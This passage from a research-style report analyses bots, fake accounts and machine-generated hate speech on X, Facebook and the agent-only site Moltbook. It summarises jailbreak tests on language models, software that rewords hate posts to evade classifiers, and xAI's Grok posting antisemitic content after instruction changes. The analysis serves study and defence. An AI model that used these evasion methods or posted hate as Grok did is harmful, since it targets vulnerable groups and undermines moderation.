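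Some accounts also earn nothing until they have built an audience. In July 2026 X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply to people automatically. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said most of them were trying to gain followers and attract offers of paid promotion from AI companies (Fernandez, 2026, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts and narrates the sweep live*). For such accounts, the chance of removal matters more than the formula suggests. Halving the daily removal rate from 10% to 5% raises the share of accounts that survive a month from about 4% to about 21%, a fivefold increase.

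The chance of removal also varies. A platform that recognises one account in a network may delete the whole network on the same day, and operators change their methods in response. Bier described one spammer who had changed methods 40 times in six months, Search Engine Journal reports. Working out a new method takes the same effort whether the operator runs ten accounts or 10,000, so frequent changes in detection probably hurt small operators most.

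Operators with political aims may not need revenue. Meta told MPs that the six covert influence networks in its report on the first half of 2026 had about 1,450 Facebook accounts between them, so a $1 charge per account would be trivial for a government. Such networks can also reach many people with few accounts. In the British Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the chair, Emily Thornberry, cited 1,300 accounts in Iran that posted as Scottish nationalists and had drawn 224 million views on X, or about 170,000 per account.

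A platform could therefore have far more political manipulation without a visible change in its total number of fake accounts. At the same hearing, David Agranovich of Meta said that losing accounts is often not the biggest setback for the people behind these operations, and that indictments and sanctions can be much more effective.

### Bots on Twitter after the purchase

Musk's purchase of Twitter is the only loosening of moderation after which outside researchers could measure bots in any detail, but it is a poor test of speech rules alone because Twitter also lost most of its staff. In the 2023 audit, Hickey and colleagues compared Botometer scores for 2,677 accounts that posted in the two months before the purchase with scores for 7,907 accounts that posted in the two months after. Average scores rose overall and for two types of bot, spammers and fake followers.

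Scores fell for "astroturf" bots, which fake grassroots support for politicians. This is surprising because the midterm elections came shortly after the purchase. The researchers also compared December with the first five weeks under Musk, in case new measures against spam had needed time to work, but overall scores hadn't fallen.

These samples were large enough to detect small differences, but Botometer can't score banned accounts, and Twitter had more time to ban the bots in the earlier group. The later group could therefore have scored higher even if the number of bots had stayed the same.

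In their 2025 study, Hickey and colleagues also applied their three tests for coordinated accounts, based on hashtags, reposts and timing. Each test identified a group of between 4,000 and 5,000 accounts out of 3.1 million. None of the three groups posted significantly more or less per day after the purchase. Likes and reposts per post didn't change significantly either, except in the hashtag group, where reposts per post rose and likes per post changed.

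One of the paper's headings states that inauthentic activity increased, but the text below it reports no significant change. The result also depends on the cutoffs. With the strictest cutoffs, the change in posting was statistically significant for the hashtag and timing groups. This change was presumably an increase, since the paper concludes that there was no decrease.

The behaviour of these accounts may have had little to do with Twitter's policies. The two largest hashtag clusters contained 222 and 205 accounts that mixed nonsense English with Chinese hashtags about football, many of them advertising World Cup betting. The World Cup began in November 2022, about three weeks after the purchase, which gave this group a new reason to post more. In the other two groups, the most common topic was the civil war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. The two sides in that war signed a peace agreement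 six days after the purchase, which gave those groups a reason to post less.

Many of the accounts may not have been bots. Coordinated accounts had higher bot scores than random ones, but people campaigning about a war also repost the same things at the same time. The timing test even flagged the official account of the National Basketball Association. The comparison also seems to include only accounts that posted both before and after the purchase. If so, it couldn't detect bots created afterwards, the ones looser account controls should have affected most.

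### What 200 accounts can show

To look for bots more directly, Hickey and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen accounts from before the purchase and 100 from after it. The later accounts had higher scores (p = 0.01, meaning a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 1 time in 100 if nothing had changed). The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.11) when they instead compared the accounts behind 100 random posts from each period, which gives more weight to accounts that post a lot.

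They interpret the two results to mean there may have been more active bots, but not necessarily more posts by bots. That could happen if operators opened more accounts but posted less from each, which would be a sensible way to avoid detection.

The samples are too small to support that distinction. With 100 accounts in each group, the p-values imply that a later account would score higher than an earlier one about 61% of the time in the first comparison and, if the second difference was also a rise, about 57% of the time in the second. If nothing had changed, the figure would be 50%. Each estimate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the two results are compatible, even though only one is statistically significant.

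Samples of this size can also miss large changes. If bots rose from 10% of accounts before the purchase to 20% after it, a comparison of 100 accounts from each period would find a statistically significant difference only about half the time, even with a perfect detector.

The third piece of evidence is the use of "cashtags", such as $ETH for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which spammers often use to promote coins. Cashtag use fell before the purchase and rose after it, and both trends were highly significant. Hickey and colleagues rightly call this a weak measure of inauthentic activity. Accounts that used cashtags had an average bot score of 1.55 out of 5, compared with 0.98 for random accounts, both well below the cutoffs that studies normally use to classify an account as a bot. Cryptocurrency prices also fell for most of 2022 and recovered in early 2023, so cashtag use by real investors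 would probably have fallen and risen too.

This evidence is enough to reject the idea that Musk had defeated the spam bots by June 2023, but it doesn't establish that they became more common, let alone that looser speech rules were the reason. Researchers outside the company can't easily extend the study. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Hate speech has increased by 50 % on the social network X* (2025) that academic access to Twitter's data ended around September 2023 and that such research is now "basically impossible". Later evidence about bots on X comes mostly from the company itself.

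### Charges and payments at X

X has since changed several things that affect whether a bot is profitable. It charges for its API, the official channel through which software reads and writes posts, and the price rises with usage. X's representative told the Foreign Affairs Committee that the company had also barred accounts from replying automatically unless somebody mentions them.

These measures raise costs for developers who follow the rules. A spammer can avoid them by using software to control an ordinary web browser, at the risk of a ban. The charges and restrictions certainly affected the researchers who used to measure bots, so they may have done more to limit what we know about bots than to reduce their number.

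Paid verification could deter bots or encourage them. Since late 2022, X has sold its blue checkmark as part of a subscription that costs several dollars a month, more than the $1.50 a month that the bot in the model brings in. But a subscription also makes an account look more credible, and since mid-2023 X has shared revenue with subscribers whose posts attract a lot of engagement. Together, these policies should discourage operators with thousands of unpopular accounts and reward those who can get a few accounts widely read. The 2025 study ends too early to show the payments' effect.

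X's complaints suggest that money attracts a good deal of spam. On 28 March 2026, Bier said that Japan had more reply spam than any other country and that foreign "monetization groups" were targeting it (Ami, 2026, *X may continue its ban wave*). If these groups are after X's payments, X is funding the spam it deletes and could reduce it by paying for something other than engagement. That wouldn't deter the chatbot accounts looking for promotion deals, because AI companies would be paying them.

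### Purges at X

X has also announced several large purges. In October 2025 it said it had removed 1.7 million bots that posted reply spam, and on 9 April 2026 Bier said it was suspending 208 bots a minute, Social Media Today reports. These numbers are small compared with the company's routine totals.

| Period | What the company reported | Suspensions per minute |
|---|---|---|
| May and June 2018 | 70 million suspensions | about 800 |
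| 2024 | 799 million suspensions for spam and manipulation | about 1,500 |
| April 2026 | 208 bots a minute | 208 |

Twitter was already suspending accounts en masse in 2018, long before Musk loosened the speech rules. Fortune (2018) reports that Twitter confirmed the 2018 total to the Washington Post. X removed 1.7 million bots in October 2025, fewer than the number of accounts it suspended on an average day in 2024.

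The totals probably measure different things. X's representative told MPs that many suspensions happen before an account posts anything, and that X blocks billions of attempts a day to open accounts. The April 2026 purge affected accounts that people knew, and users noticed their follower counts drop. Deleting an established account may help readers more than blocking many accounts that never posted.

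Even X's annual figures are inconsistent. Fernández's letter gives 465.9 million suspensions for spam and manipulation in the year to September 2024, and 282.6 million for "multiple accounts and coordination" in the following year. The total for those two years, which include all of 2024, is 748.5 million, less than the 799 million X reported for 2024 alone. The most likely explanation is that the renamed category covers fewer violations. The apparent 39% fall therefore doesn't show whether there were fewer bots or X was catching fewer of them.

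None of these figures measures how many bots remain. When an MP asked whether X's 600 million or so active users were all real, X's representative said yes, then said the company was "quite confident". The MP cited academic research from 2024 that put inauthentic accounts at around 12% of active users, and the representative said he didn't know the research.

Purges also remove real people's accounts. Developments Today's *X is suspending bots at scale*, which summarises reporting by WIRED, describes human users who lost their accounts in 2026. Some rarely or never posted and had used a separate account to view adult material privately. An account that follows many others and never posts looks much like a fake follower, so people can lose their accounts under strict controls without breaking any rule about speech.

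### Fake accounts on Facebook

Meta is a better test than Twitter of whether speech rules affect bots, because it loosened enforcement of speech rules in January 2025 without announcing that it would do the same for fake accounts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) excludes actions against large spam attacks from its estimate of mistaken removals. On Instagram, Meta removed more spam in that quarter after adjusting its automatic detection. *Meta cracks down on Facebook content fraud* (Akintaro, 2025) reports that Meta also took action against about 500,000 Facebook accounts for spam or fake engagement in the first half of 2025.

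If bots respond mainly to account controls, the share of fake accounts shouldn't have changed much. Meta publishes an estimate of that share in its filings under a European code on disinformation. The figures below come from Meta's *Report March 2025* (2025), *Report September 2025* (2025) and *Report March 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Fake accounts on Facebook | Share of what | Fake accounts Meta acted against |
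|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 3% | monthly active users | 1.1 billion |
| October–December 2024 | 3% | monthly active users | 1.4 billion |
| January–March 2025 | 3% | monthly active users | 1.0 billion |
| April–June 2025 | 4% | monthly active users | 687 million |
| July–September 2025 | 4% | daily active people | 692 million |
| October–December 2025 | 5% | daily active people | 1.1 billion |

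The 3% and 5% figures, a year apart, aren't comparable because Meta changed the denominator from monthly to daily users halfway through. Suppose 4 of every 100 monthly users are fake, and all the fakes but only 70% of the real users are active on a given day. The fakes would then make up 5.6% of daily users, without anyone creating a new fake account.

The two remaining increases, in the second and fourth quarters of 2025, don't depend on the switch. Each could be small, because Meta rounds to whole numbers, so a rise from 3.4% to 3.6% would appear as 3% to 4%. But both came after the loosening, so some real growth in fake accounts is likely. On a service with two billion daily users, one percentage point is 20 million accounts.

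That growth still isn't good evidence against looser speech rules. Meta had long put the share at 5% before lowering its estimate to 3%, according to Social Media Today, so the latest figure is a return to its earlier estimate. Language models also became cheaper and better that same year, which would have made fake accounts more profitable under any speech rules. Meta's figure also includes fake accounts run by people, not only those run by software.

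The number of fake accounts Meta acts against is even less informative. Facebook (2019) gave the example of a spammer who tries to open a million accounts from one internet address. Facebook deletes them at once, so they add a million to its removals but never count as active users. One clumsy attack can therefore double a day's removals while the share of fake users stays the same.

Annual removals of fake accounts have varied widely. PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* (2026) reports that they fell from 5.8 billion in 2022 to 2.62 billion in 2023, well before Meta changed its speech rules, then rose to 4.33 billion in 2024 and fell to 3.5 billion in 2025. VAB, which compiled the numbers, is a trade body for video advertisers that compete with Facebook, but the numbers come from Meta's own reports.

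Meta's software can recognise nearly all these accounts without help. Meta told MPs that it found 99.9% of those it acted against in late 2025 before any user reported them. Like the similar statistic for hate speech, this doesn't show how many accounts Meta missed.

The most damaging accounts may be those that earn far more than a few cents a day. Meta took down 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in South-East Asia and the Middle East in 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). A fraudster who expects to take thousands of dollars from one victim can afford verification, adverts and a person to write the messages.

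The platform may earn money from the same fraudster. PPC Land cites internal documents, first reported by Reuters, in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. It also cites a New York Times report that Meta let advertisers collect 8 to 32 strikes for financial fraud before banning them. In the model, that tolerance lowers *h* for the accounts with the highest *r*, and it is unrelated to how freely Meta lets people speak.

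## How does machine-generated abuse differ from abuse written by people?

Platforms' hate speech rules apply to a post whether a person or a language model wrote it. But the systems that enforce them developed around human authors, who need time to write, often repeat each other and usually don't want to lose their accounts. The table shows how machine-generated abuse differs.

| What moderation relies on | Abuse written by people | Machine-generated abuse |
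|---|---|---|
| Writing takes effort | Every post costs somebody time | An extra post costs almost nothing |
| Recognisable wording | Often contains slurs or open threats | Depends on the model, because some refuse to write open hate and others don't |
| Repetition | People copy and share the same material | Every copy can have different wording |
| Fear of penalties | Warnings make many authors more careful | Warnings don't affect software, though they may affect its operator |
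| An identifiable author | The person who posted | The operator, the model's developer, the platform, or several of them |

People can post machine-generated insults from ordinary accounts, and bots can repost insults that people wrote. Account controls can stop bots but do little about people who post generated insults themselves.

### Cost and volume

*HateBench* (Shen, Wu et al., 2025) describes an early case of automated hate on 4chan, a site with few rules. Bots used GPT-4chan, a language model trained on the site's notoriously racist politics board, to publish 15,000 posts in a day, around 10% of all posts there. A person writing one post a minute without sleeping would need more than ten days to write that many. 4chan lets people post without an account, so there were no accounts to limit or suspend.

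Automating the writing makes little difference to someone who enjoys insulting strangers, since the effort never deterred them much. It matters more to operators who would otherwise pay writers, because nearly free content greatly increases the profit from each bot. It could also let one person run a harassment campaign that used to require a group.

*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) draws on six-hour workshops with 43 experts on hate and harassment, scams, child safety, elections and violent extremism. The experts said generative AI increases the scale and speed of attacks and makes harmful content easier to create. They expected attackers to outpace existing defences at first, and better AI defences to follow. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, and most of the paper's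 researchers work at Google, which sells AI models and moderates platforms.

### What language models refuse to write

For HateBench, Shen and colleagues asked six language models for positive, neutral and negative statements about 34 groups, defined by characteristics such as race, religion and disability. They made each request normally and with two "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Of the 11,016 answers, 3,178 were refusals. Human annotators judged 3,641 of the others hateful and 4,197 harmless. About nine in ten of the hateful answers came from jailbroken models.

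In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the same prompts and three newer models. Each model produced 1,836 answers.

| Model | Hateful answers in the original test | Hateful answers in the 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 |
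| GPT-5-nano | not tested | 0 |
| GPT-OSS | not tested | 0 |
| Mistral-Instruct | not tested | 1,253 |

The increase for OPT is suspicious because both tests used the same version of the model. Becker and colleagues couldn't label all the answers by hand, so they used another model, GPT-5-mini. In a sample they checked, its labels differed from human judgments on 36% of OPT's answers, mostly because it labeled harmless text as hateful. Its labels matched human judgments on all the sampled answers from GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, so the zeros are more reliable than the increases.

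Those zeros show that neither of the two old jailbreaks works on GPT-4, GPT-5-nano or GPT-OSS, but other prompts might. One still worked on GPT-3.5. An abuser can also switch models. The version of Mistral-Instruct that wrote the most hate is free to download and small enough to run on a good home computer. Refusals by the leading companies' models therefore make hate less convenient to generate, but people can still generate it.

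Refusals may also push people who use commercial models towards other kinds of harm. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an attempt to use ChatGPT to write short insults about Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. The models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li. But the same people also posed online as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students and mothers, to encourage criticism of the country. Hate speech rules don't cover polite comments from such accounts, though rules against inauthentic accounts do.

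### Do hate speech classifiers work on generated text?

Shen and colleagues ran eight hate speech classifiers on the HateBench texts and reported their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. TweetHate had the highest score, 0.864. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.852 and Perspective scored 0.821.

These scores don't show that a platform could rely on the classifiers to remove generated hate automatically, because nearly half of the test texts were hateful, compared with 0.29% of posts on Twitter. TweetHate's reported precision and recall imply that it caught 81% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged about 8.5% of the harmless ones. At those rates, fewer than 3% of the posts it flagged on Twitter would be hateful. The real share would probably be higher, because the harmless test texts were all about identity groups and many contained swearing,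 which makes them harder to classify than ordinary posts.

The study's best-known finding, that classifiers get worse as language models improve, is weak evidence that hate written by newer models is harder to catch. Perspective's score fell from 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 to 0.621 on text from GPT-4, but much of that fall came from false alarms. Swearing appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless answers, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and Perspective wrongly flagged more than half of GPT-4's harmless answers. TweetHate's score barely changed, falling from 0.840 to 0.824.

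Classifiers generally did better on the generated texts than on people's posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. In the 2026 test, Perspective scored 0.933 on GPT-3.5's text and 0.484 on the human posts. This doesn't mean that machine-written hate is easier to detect in general, because the models were given blunt requests for statements about a named group, and the hateful text they produced tended to be direct. Human posts often depend on a joke or an earlier reply that the classifier isn't given.

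Classifiers make some of the same mistakes on machine-generated text as on text written by people. With the cutoff Becker and colleagues chose, Perspective correctly flagged 87 generated texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508. One text classifiers wrongly flagged said that gay people are awesome.

An abuser can also deliberately reword posts to avoid detection. Shen and colleagues tested software that makes small changes to a hateful post until a classifier no longer flags it. The most effective method succeeded about 97% of the time. Becker and colleagues got similar results on the same 120 posts, but found that OpenAI's tool had not flagged 5% of them even before any changes. On a fresh sample, success rates were about six percentage points lower on average. The method needed to query a classifier hundreds of times per post and see its scores. That was easy with a public service,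 but a platform can keep its own classifier's scores secret and limit repeated attempts.

### Hate without hateful words

A language model can also make a hateful post sound reasonable. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) tested this in *SoftHateBench* by using a language model to turn 4,745 hateful posts from existing collections into arguments. Each argument combined a widely shared value, such as public safety, with a claim about the target group, and left the reader to draw the hostile conclusion. They then made two more versions of each argument, one that replaced the group's name with a coded reference and one that disguised the argument as an ordinary social media post with disclaimers.

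The researchers tested 12 systems, including hate speech classifiers and general-purpose language models. Three annotators also checked 500 examples of each generated version to see whether a reader could infer a hostile view. The last column below is calculated from their results and gives the highest possible detection rate if the systems flagged only texts that the annotators would have accepted as hostile.

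| Version of the post | Flagged as hateful, on average | Hostile according to annotators | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human post | 76.8% | not checked | not calculated |
| Polite argument | 43.5% | 85% | 51% |
| Argument with a coded group name | 32.9% | 76% | 43% |
| Disguised as an ordinary post | 21.2% | 64% | 33% |

Some of the posts that seemed to be missed weren't clearly hateful, so the real drop in detection is smaller than the headline drop. But it is still large. Even GPT-5-mini, which flagged 91.6% of the original posts, flagged only about half of the disguised ones.

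Su and colleagues didn't include harmless posts in this test, so a system that labeled every post hateful would have scored 100%. This is a serious gap, because a platform that flagged every worried comment about immigration and public safety would remove a lot of ordinary political discussion.

The researchers argue that the systems fail because they can't reconstruct the missing steps of the argument. Adding the implied premise to the disguised posts raised one small model's detection rate from 23.0% to 92.4%. But the premise can be a plain statement that the group harms the community, so adding it makes much of the hostility explicit again. The experiment shows that the model recognises explicit hostility, which was already fairly clear from the original posts.

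People wrote this kind of hate long before language models existed. A better classifier may not be enough to deal with it, since many of these arguments don't break platforms' rules. If language models shift abuse in this direction, how strictly platforms enforce their rules will matter less, because enforcement doesn't affect posts that comply.

### Variety and duplicate matching

Platforms find some banned images and videos by comparing new uploads with a database of hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of known examples. Kelley and colleagues report that an industry database of terrorist material contained over 2.3 million hashes in early 2024, covering 408,000 distinct items. Matching works because people keep sharing the same material, but a newly generated image has no entry in the database.

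In 2023, the clearing house that receives reports of child abuse material in the United States got a million reports in one day for the first time, because of a single viral meme. Staff could cope only because software grouped the duplicates. A million different generated images would be much harder to handle.

Detecting hate speech depends less on matching, because people already express it in so many ways. Platforms mostly use classifiers and user reports instead. For text, variety hinders the detection of coordinated accounts more, because a search for identical messages fails once a language model rewords each post, as the TeleTwin experiment showed.

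### Recognising AI-written posts

If a platform can't recognise abuse from its wording, it could try to detect that a machine wrote it. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues built a test for this in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), using 73,521 real messages in 17 languages from 6,326 Reddit and Telegram users. For each message, they had language models imitate the user and write a reply at the same point in the conversation. The models received a description of the user and, in half of the set-ups, examples of the user's earlier conversations. This produced 263,594 pairs of human and generated messages.

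AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a generated message above a human one, so guessing scores 0.5. Existing detectors scored between 0.60 and 0.70, while the best detector trained on the new data reached 0.969 on messages from users it hadn't seen. It did worse when the message was short, when the generating model was larger and when that model had seen the user's past conversations, all of which are realistic conditions on social media. In Chinese, it scored only 0.733.

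The researchers tested the new detectors on real bots, using posts from the Twitter botnet that Yang and Menczer found in 2023. (Menczer also co-wrote the new study.) On single posts, the detectors scored only about 0.72. When the researchers averaged scores across all of an account's posts, the best detector reached 0.989. With 20 posts per account, it still scored about 0.97. Averaging helps because one short post contains little evidence of who wrote it, and errors on individual posts tend to cancel out.

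As a rough calculation, suppose a detector's scores for humans and machines follow bell curves of the same width, and a platform sets the cutoff so that it wrongly flags 1% of human accounts or posts. Among 1,000 accounts, 50 of them run by AI, a detector with an AUC of 0.989 would catch about 41 of the AI accounts and wrongly flag about 10 human ones. Among 1,000 single posts, 50 of them AI-generated, a detector with an AUC of 0.72 would catch about 3 of the generated posts and wrongly flag about 10 human ones.

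Even the account-level result is probably too optimistic for current bots. Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge that the botnet dates from before language models reached their current quality and consisted of accounts inadvertently exposed as bots. An operator could also post only a few times from each account, which makes limits on new accounts more useful.

Detecting that a text is AI-written also doesn't show that it's abusive. Many people use language models to translate or polish their writing, so penalising AI-written text would disproportionately affect people writing in a second language. Trokhymovych and colleagues say their detectors shouldn't be used to ban accounts automatically and that people should review any penalty.

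### A faked video of a Scottish councillor

In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a short, apparently AI-generated video of a Labour councillor in Scotland. The fake councillor said that refugees were welcome even if they raped women, because white people did that too. The video appeared in an album with a photograph of the real councillor and other named women at a protest against the far right.

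The councillor and another person reported the video to Meta, whose systems didn't prioritise it for human review. Both appealed, and again nobody at Meta looked at it. One of them then appealed to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. Once the board raised the case, Meta concluded that the video broke no rules and didn't need a label saying it was made with AI.

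The Oversight Board overruled Meta on 17 September 2026, about ten months after the post. According to its decision, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, a majority found that the video was hate speech because it accused refugees as a whole of sexual crimes. Meta had argued that it referred only to some refugees. A minority thought that the video attacked the councillor's supposed opinions rather than refugees, and that political speech should be harder to remove.

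That disagreement did not depend on AI, because the board would have faced the same question if somebody had printed the invented quotation under a photograph. But the video made the quotation more believable, and it let an anonymous user attribute invented words to a local politician who had few resources to respond. It also attacked refugees through a sentence that seemed to welcome them, which would be hard for a classifier to recognise.

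The board considered the deception separately. If the video hadn't been hate speech, a majority would have kept it up with a "High Risk AI" label. Some members preferred a milder label, while others would have removed the video because the harm was serious and Meta applies few AI labels. Meta's rule on bullying didn't require removal either, since it gives public figures less protection than private individuals.

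The case also shows a weakness of reactive enforcement, which Meta had relied on more heavily since January 2025. Two people, including the victim, reported the video, but no human reviewed their reports. The video and the rest of the album drew more than 5,000 views, which is few for Facebook but could be many for a local councillor. Removing the video ten months later probably prevented few further views.

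One case can't show how often this happens. But the board's call for heavier penalties on accounts that repeatedly share harmful deepfakes is sensible, because these penalties don't depend on matching or recognising each new fake.

### Penalties and responsibility

On Facebook, deleting a comment and warning its author roughly halved that person's violations over the following week. There is no reason to expect the same effect on a bot. A person may calm down after a warning, but a bot's operator is more likely to use the deletion to work out what the platform can detect, and then change methods.

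Penalties can still deter a bot operator if accounts are expensive to replace. So for automated abuse, the price of a new account partly replaces the embarrassment and fear of a ban that deter people.

The model's developer can intervene before abuse reaches a platform, by training the model to refuse or by banning the user, though both measures have limits. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian operators reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location, even though OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia. A developer that releases a model for download can't ban anyone from using it. The platform that removes a post may not know which model wrote it. The developer knows what a user asked for, but may not know where the text was posted.

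### When the platform's own model posts hate

In July 2025, X's own chatbot, Grok, posted hate speech on the platform. Grok is a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and it replies publicly when users mention it. xAI had bought X that March, so the same company developed the model, operated its account and enforced X's rules.

In early July, xAI changed Grok's published instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated, and to assume that opinions from the media were biased. On 8 July, Grok generated posts that praised Adolf Hitler, referred to Grok as "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind hatred of white people.

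xAI deleted many of the posts, temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text and removed the line about politically incorrect claims. On 12 July it apologised and gave a different explanation. It said an update to the software around the model had reintroduced old instructions for about 16 hours. These told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who were politically correct, and that it should match the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, this made Grok echo extremist posts by users, and the underlying language model wasn't at fault. The company removed the old code and published Grok's new instructions.

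Outsiders couldn't test whether the old instructions, the newer line or the combination was responsible. Some users had deliberately provoked the chatbot, and Musk said it had been too eager to please them. Either way, a few sentences of instructions changed how a single account behaved towards everyone who talked to it. Human hate speech on a platform comes from thousands of people, who rarely all change their behaviour at once.

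This made the problem easier to fix in one respect, since xAI could correct every future reply by rewriting the instructions, without having to deter anyone. But the usual safeguards were weaker, because a platform is unlikely to suspend its own product for breaking its rules, and the posts came from an official account that many users treated as a source of facts. The loosening was also unusual in that the company had told its own software to be less cautious, rather than allowing users to post more offensive material.

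### Volume and reach

Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence campaigns for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps the people who run them write more and translate better, but doesn't solve their main problem, which is getting their posts to an audience.

More recent cases mostly support this. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns that had used ChatGPT. According to Antoniuk's account of the report, the Iranian campaign generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew relatively few likes, views or replies. But the same operators also invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

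The Russian campaign set up a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people, who wrote much of its material themselves and apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk reports that some of the resulting stories drew enough attention for fact-checkers to examine them and officials to deny them. In both campaigns, the material that spread most widely gained credibility from what looked like an independent institution.

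OpenAI has found similar results elsewhere:

- In a campaign linked to China, OpenAI reported that most of the posts it identified got little or no observable engagement, and it found no sign that the campaign's false claims about ChatGPT had spread beyond X.
- OpenAI also described a campaign, very likely run from Russia, that posted AI-written comments on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn and seems to have reached relatively small audiences.
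- OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian network that generated batches of short comments, which accounts on X and Telegram then posted as if from different parts of the world.

This evidence is biased because OpenAI can see only the campaigns that use its own models and that it catches. More careful operators may be harder to catch and more successful. The company also has an interest in reporting that misuse of its products achieves little. Fake accounts do sometimes reach a large audience, as the Iranian accounts that posed as Scottish nationalists did.

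Low engagement is also less reassuring for harassment than for propaganda, which has to reach an audience to work, because a threat can frighten a councillor even if she is the only person who reads it. If a thousand generated threats arrive in the replies to her posts, she may see hundreds of them even if nobody else sees or likes any. A platform that ranks replies by engagement would keep most other users from seeing them.

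### Do people react differently to machine-written hate?

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same hateful post, told some that a person wrote it and others that a machine did, and compared the harm or the replies. It is therefore unclear whether an insult hurts less when people know it came from software, or whether a flood of such insults makes people think more of their neighbours hate them.

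For now, people often won't know whether a post was written by a person or a machine. In the SoftHateBench study, annotators tried to tell 155 real posts from X apart from 155 generated ones and were right only 57.1% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. They were trained and knew that some of the posts were generated, so ordinary users would probably do no better. Readers who mistake a generated post for a human one have no reason to react to it differently. If they react the same way, the results of the browser extension experiment, in which people wrote less toxic posts after seeing less toxicity, should also apply to machine-written abuse that passes as human.

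Labels might change that. A label could make a threat less frightening by showing that no angry stranger wrote it, or more frightening by suggesting that somebody took the trouble to set up a machine to attack the reader.

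## What happened on a platform where AI agents write the posts?

Moltbook is a discussion site that looks and works much like Reddit, except that its rules allow only AI agents to post and people only to read. It opened on 28 January 2026 and had 1.3 million posts by early March. The site changed its rules for agents six times in its first five weeks, so it offers a rough test of whether moderation works on them.

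### How agents join, post and vote

Entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built Moltbook with help from his own AI agent, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. The agents typically run on OpenClaw, free software that keeps a language model working in the background on its owner's computer.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins Moltbook. The agent registers with a single request to the site's server, and its owner confirms the registration by email and with a post on X. The owner also installs skill.md, a text file of instructions from the site. One instruction is to check Moltbook on a fixed schedule, which OpenClaw calls a "heartbeat". At each check, the agent downloads a second file, heartbeat.md, and follows its checklist, which is to read the feed and perhaps comment or write a post. Agents checked in every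 few hours at first, and have done so every 30 minutes since 5 February.

This lets Moltbook give most of its users new instructions within half an hour by editing one file, a power no platform has over human users.

Agents can vote posts and comments up or down, and the feed ranks posts by score. On Reddit, downvotes help moderate the site by pushing unpopular posts out of sight, but on Moltbook they had almost no such effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 6.7 million comments and found only 1,084 downvotes on them, and 97.3% of the comments had no upvotes. The ten accounts that posted the most harmful material, by the researchers' labels, received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. The researchers attribute the lack of voting to the checklist, which had no voting step until March.

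### What has become of the site

Five days after Schlicht started work, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, Platformer reports. They had posted about 124,000 times, or less than once for every ten agents. The site had left its database unsecured, so people could post as any agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers at Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts controlling the 1.5 million agents. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours at the start of February, and every agent needed new login details afterwards.

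Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook, according to an Associated Press report published by Fortune as *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The founders started at Meta six days later. A Meta executive's internal post suggests that the company mainly wanted the registry that ties each agent to a human owner, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*.

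The site kept growing under its new owner. In April it listed more than 200,000 agents with verified owners, 2 million posts and 15 million comments. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), last revised in October, reports over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Few agents stay long, though. Among those that had posted or commented at least five times by 9 March, 92.7% had already been silent for more than two days.

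### What the agents posted

Three studies used the same categories for harmful content on Moltbook. "Toxic" covers harassment, insults, hate speech and demeaning language. "Manipulative" covers rhetoric such as appeals to fear, demands for obedience and hostility to humans. "Malicious" covers scams, privacy leaks and instructions for abuse.

For *Humans welcome to observe* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues collected 44,411 posts from the platform's first days and labelled all but a few of them. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) covers 228,684 posts up to 13 February. Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled about 2.5 million items, 84% of them comments.

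| Study | Period | Toxic | Manipulative | Malicious | All harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 27–31 January | 10.4% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 18.6% |
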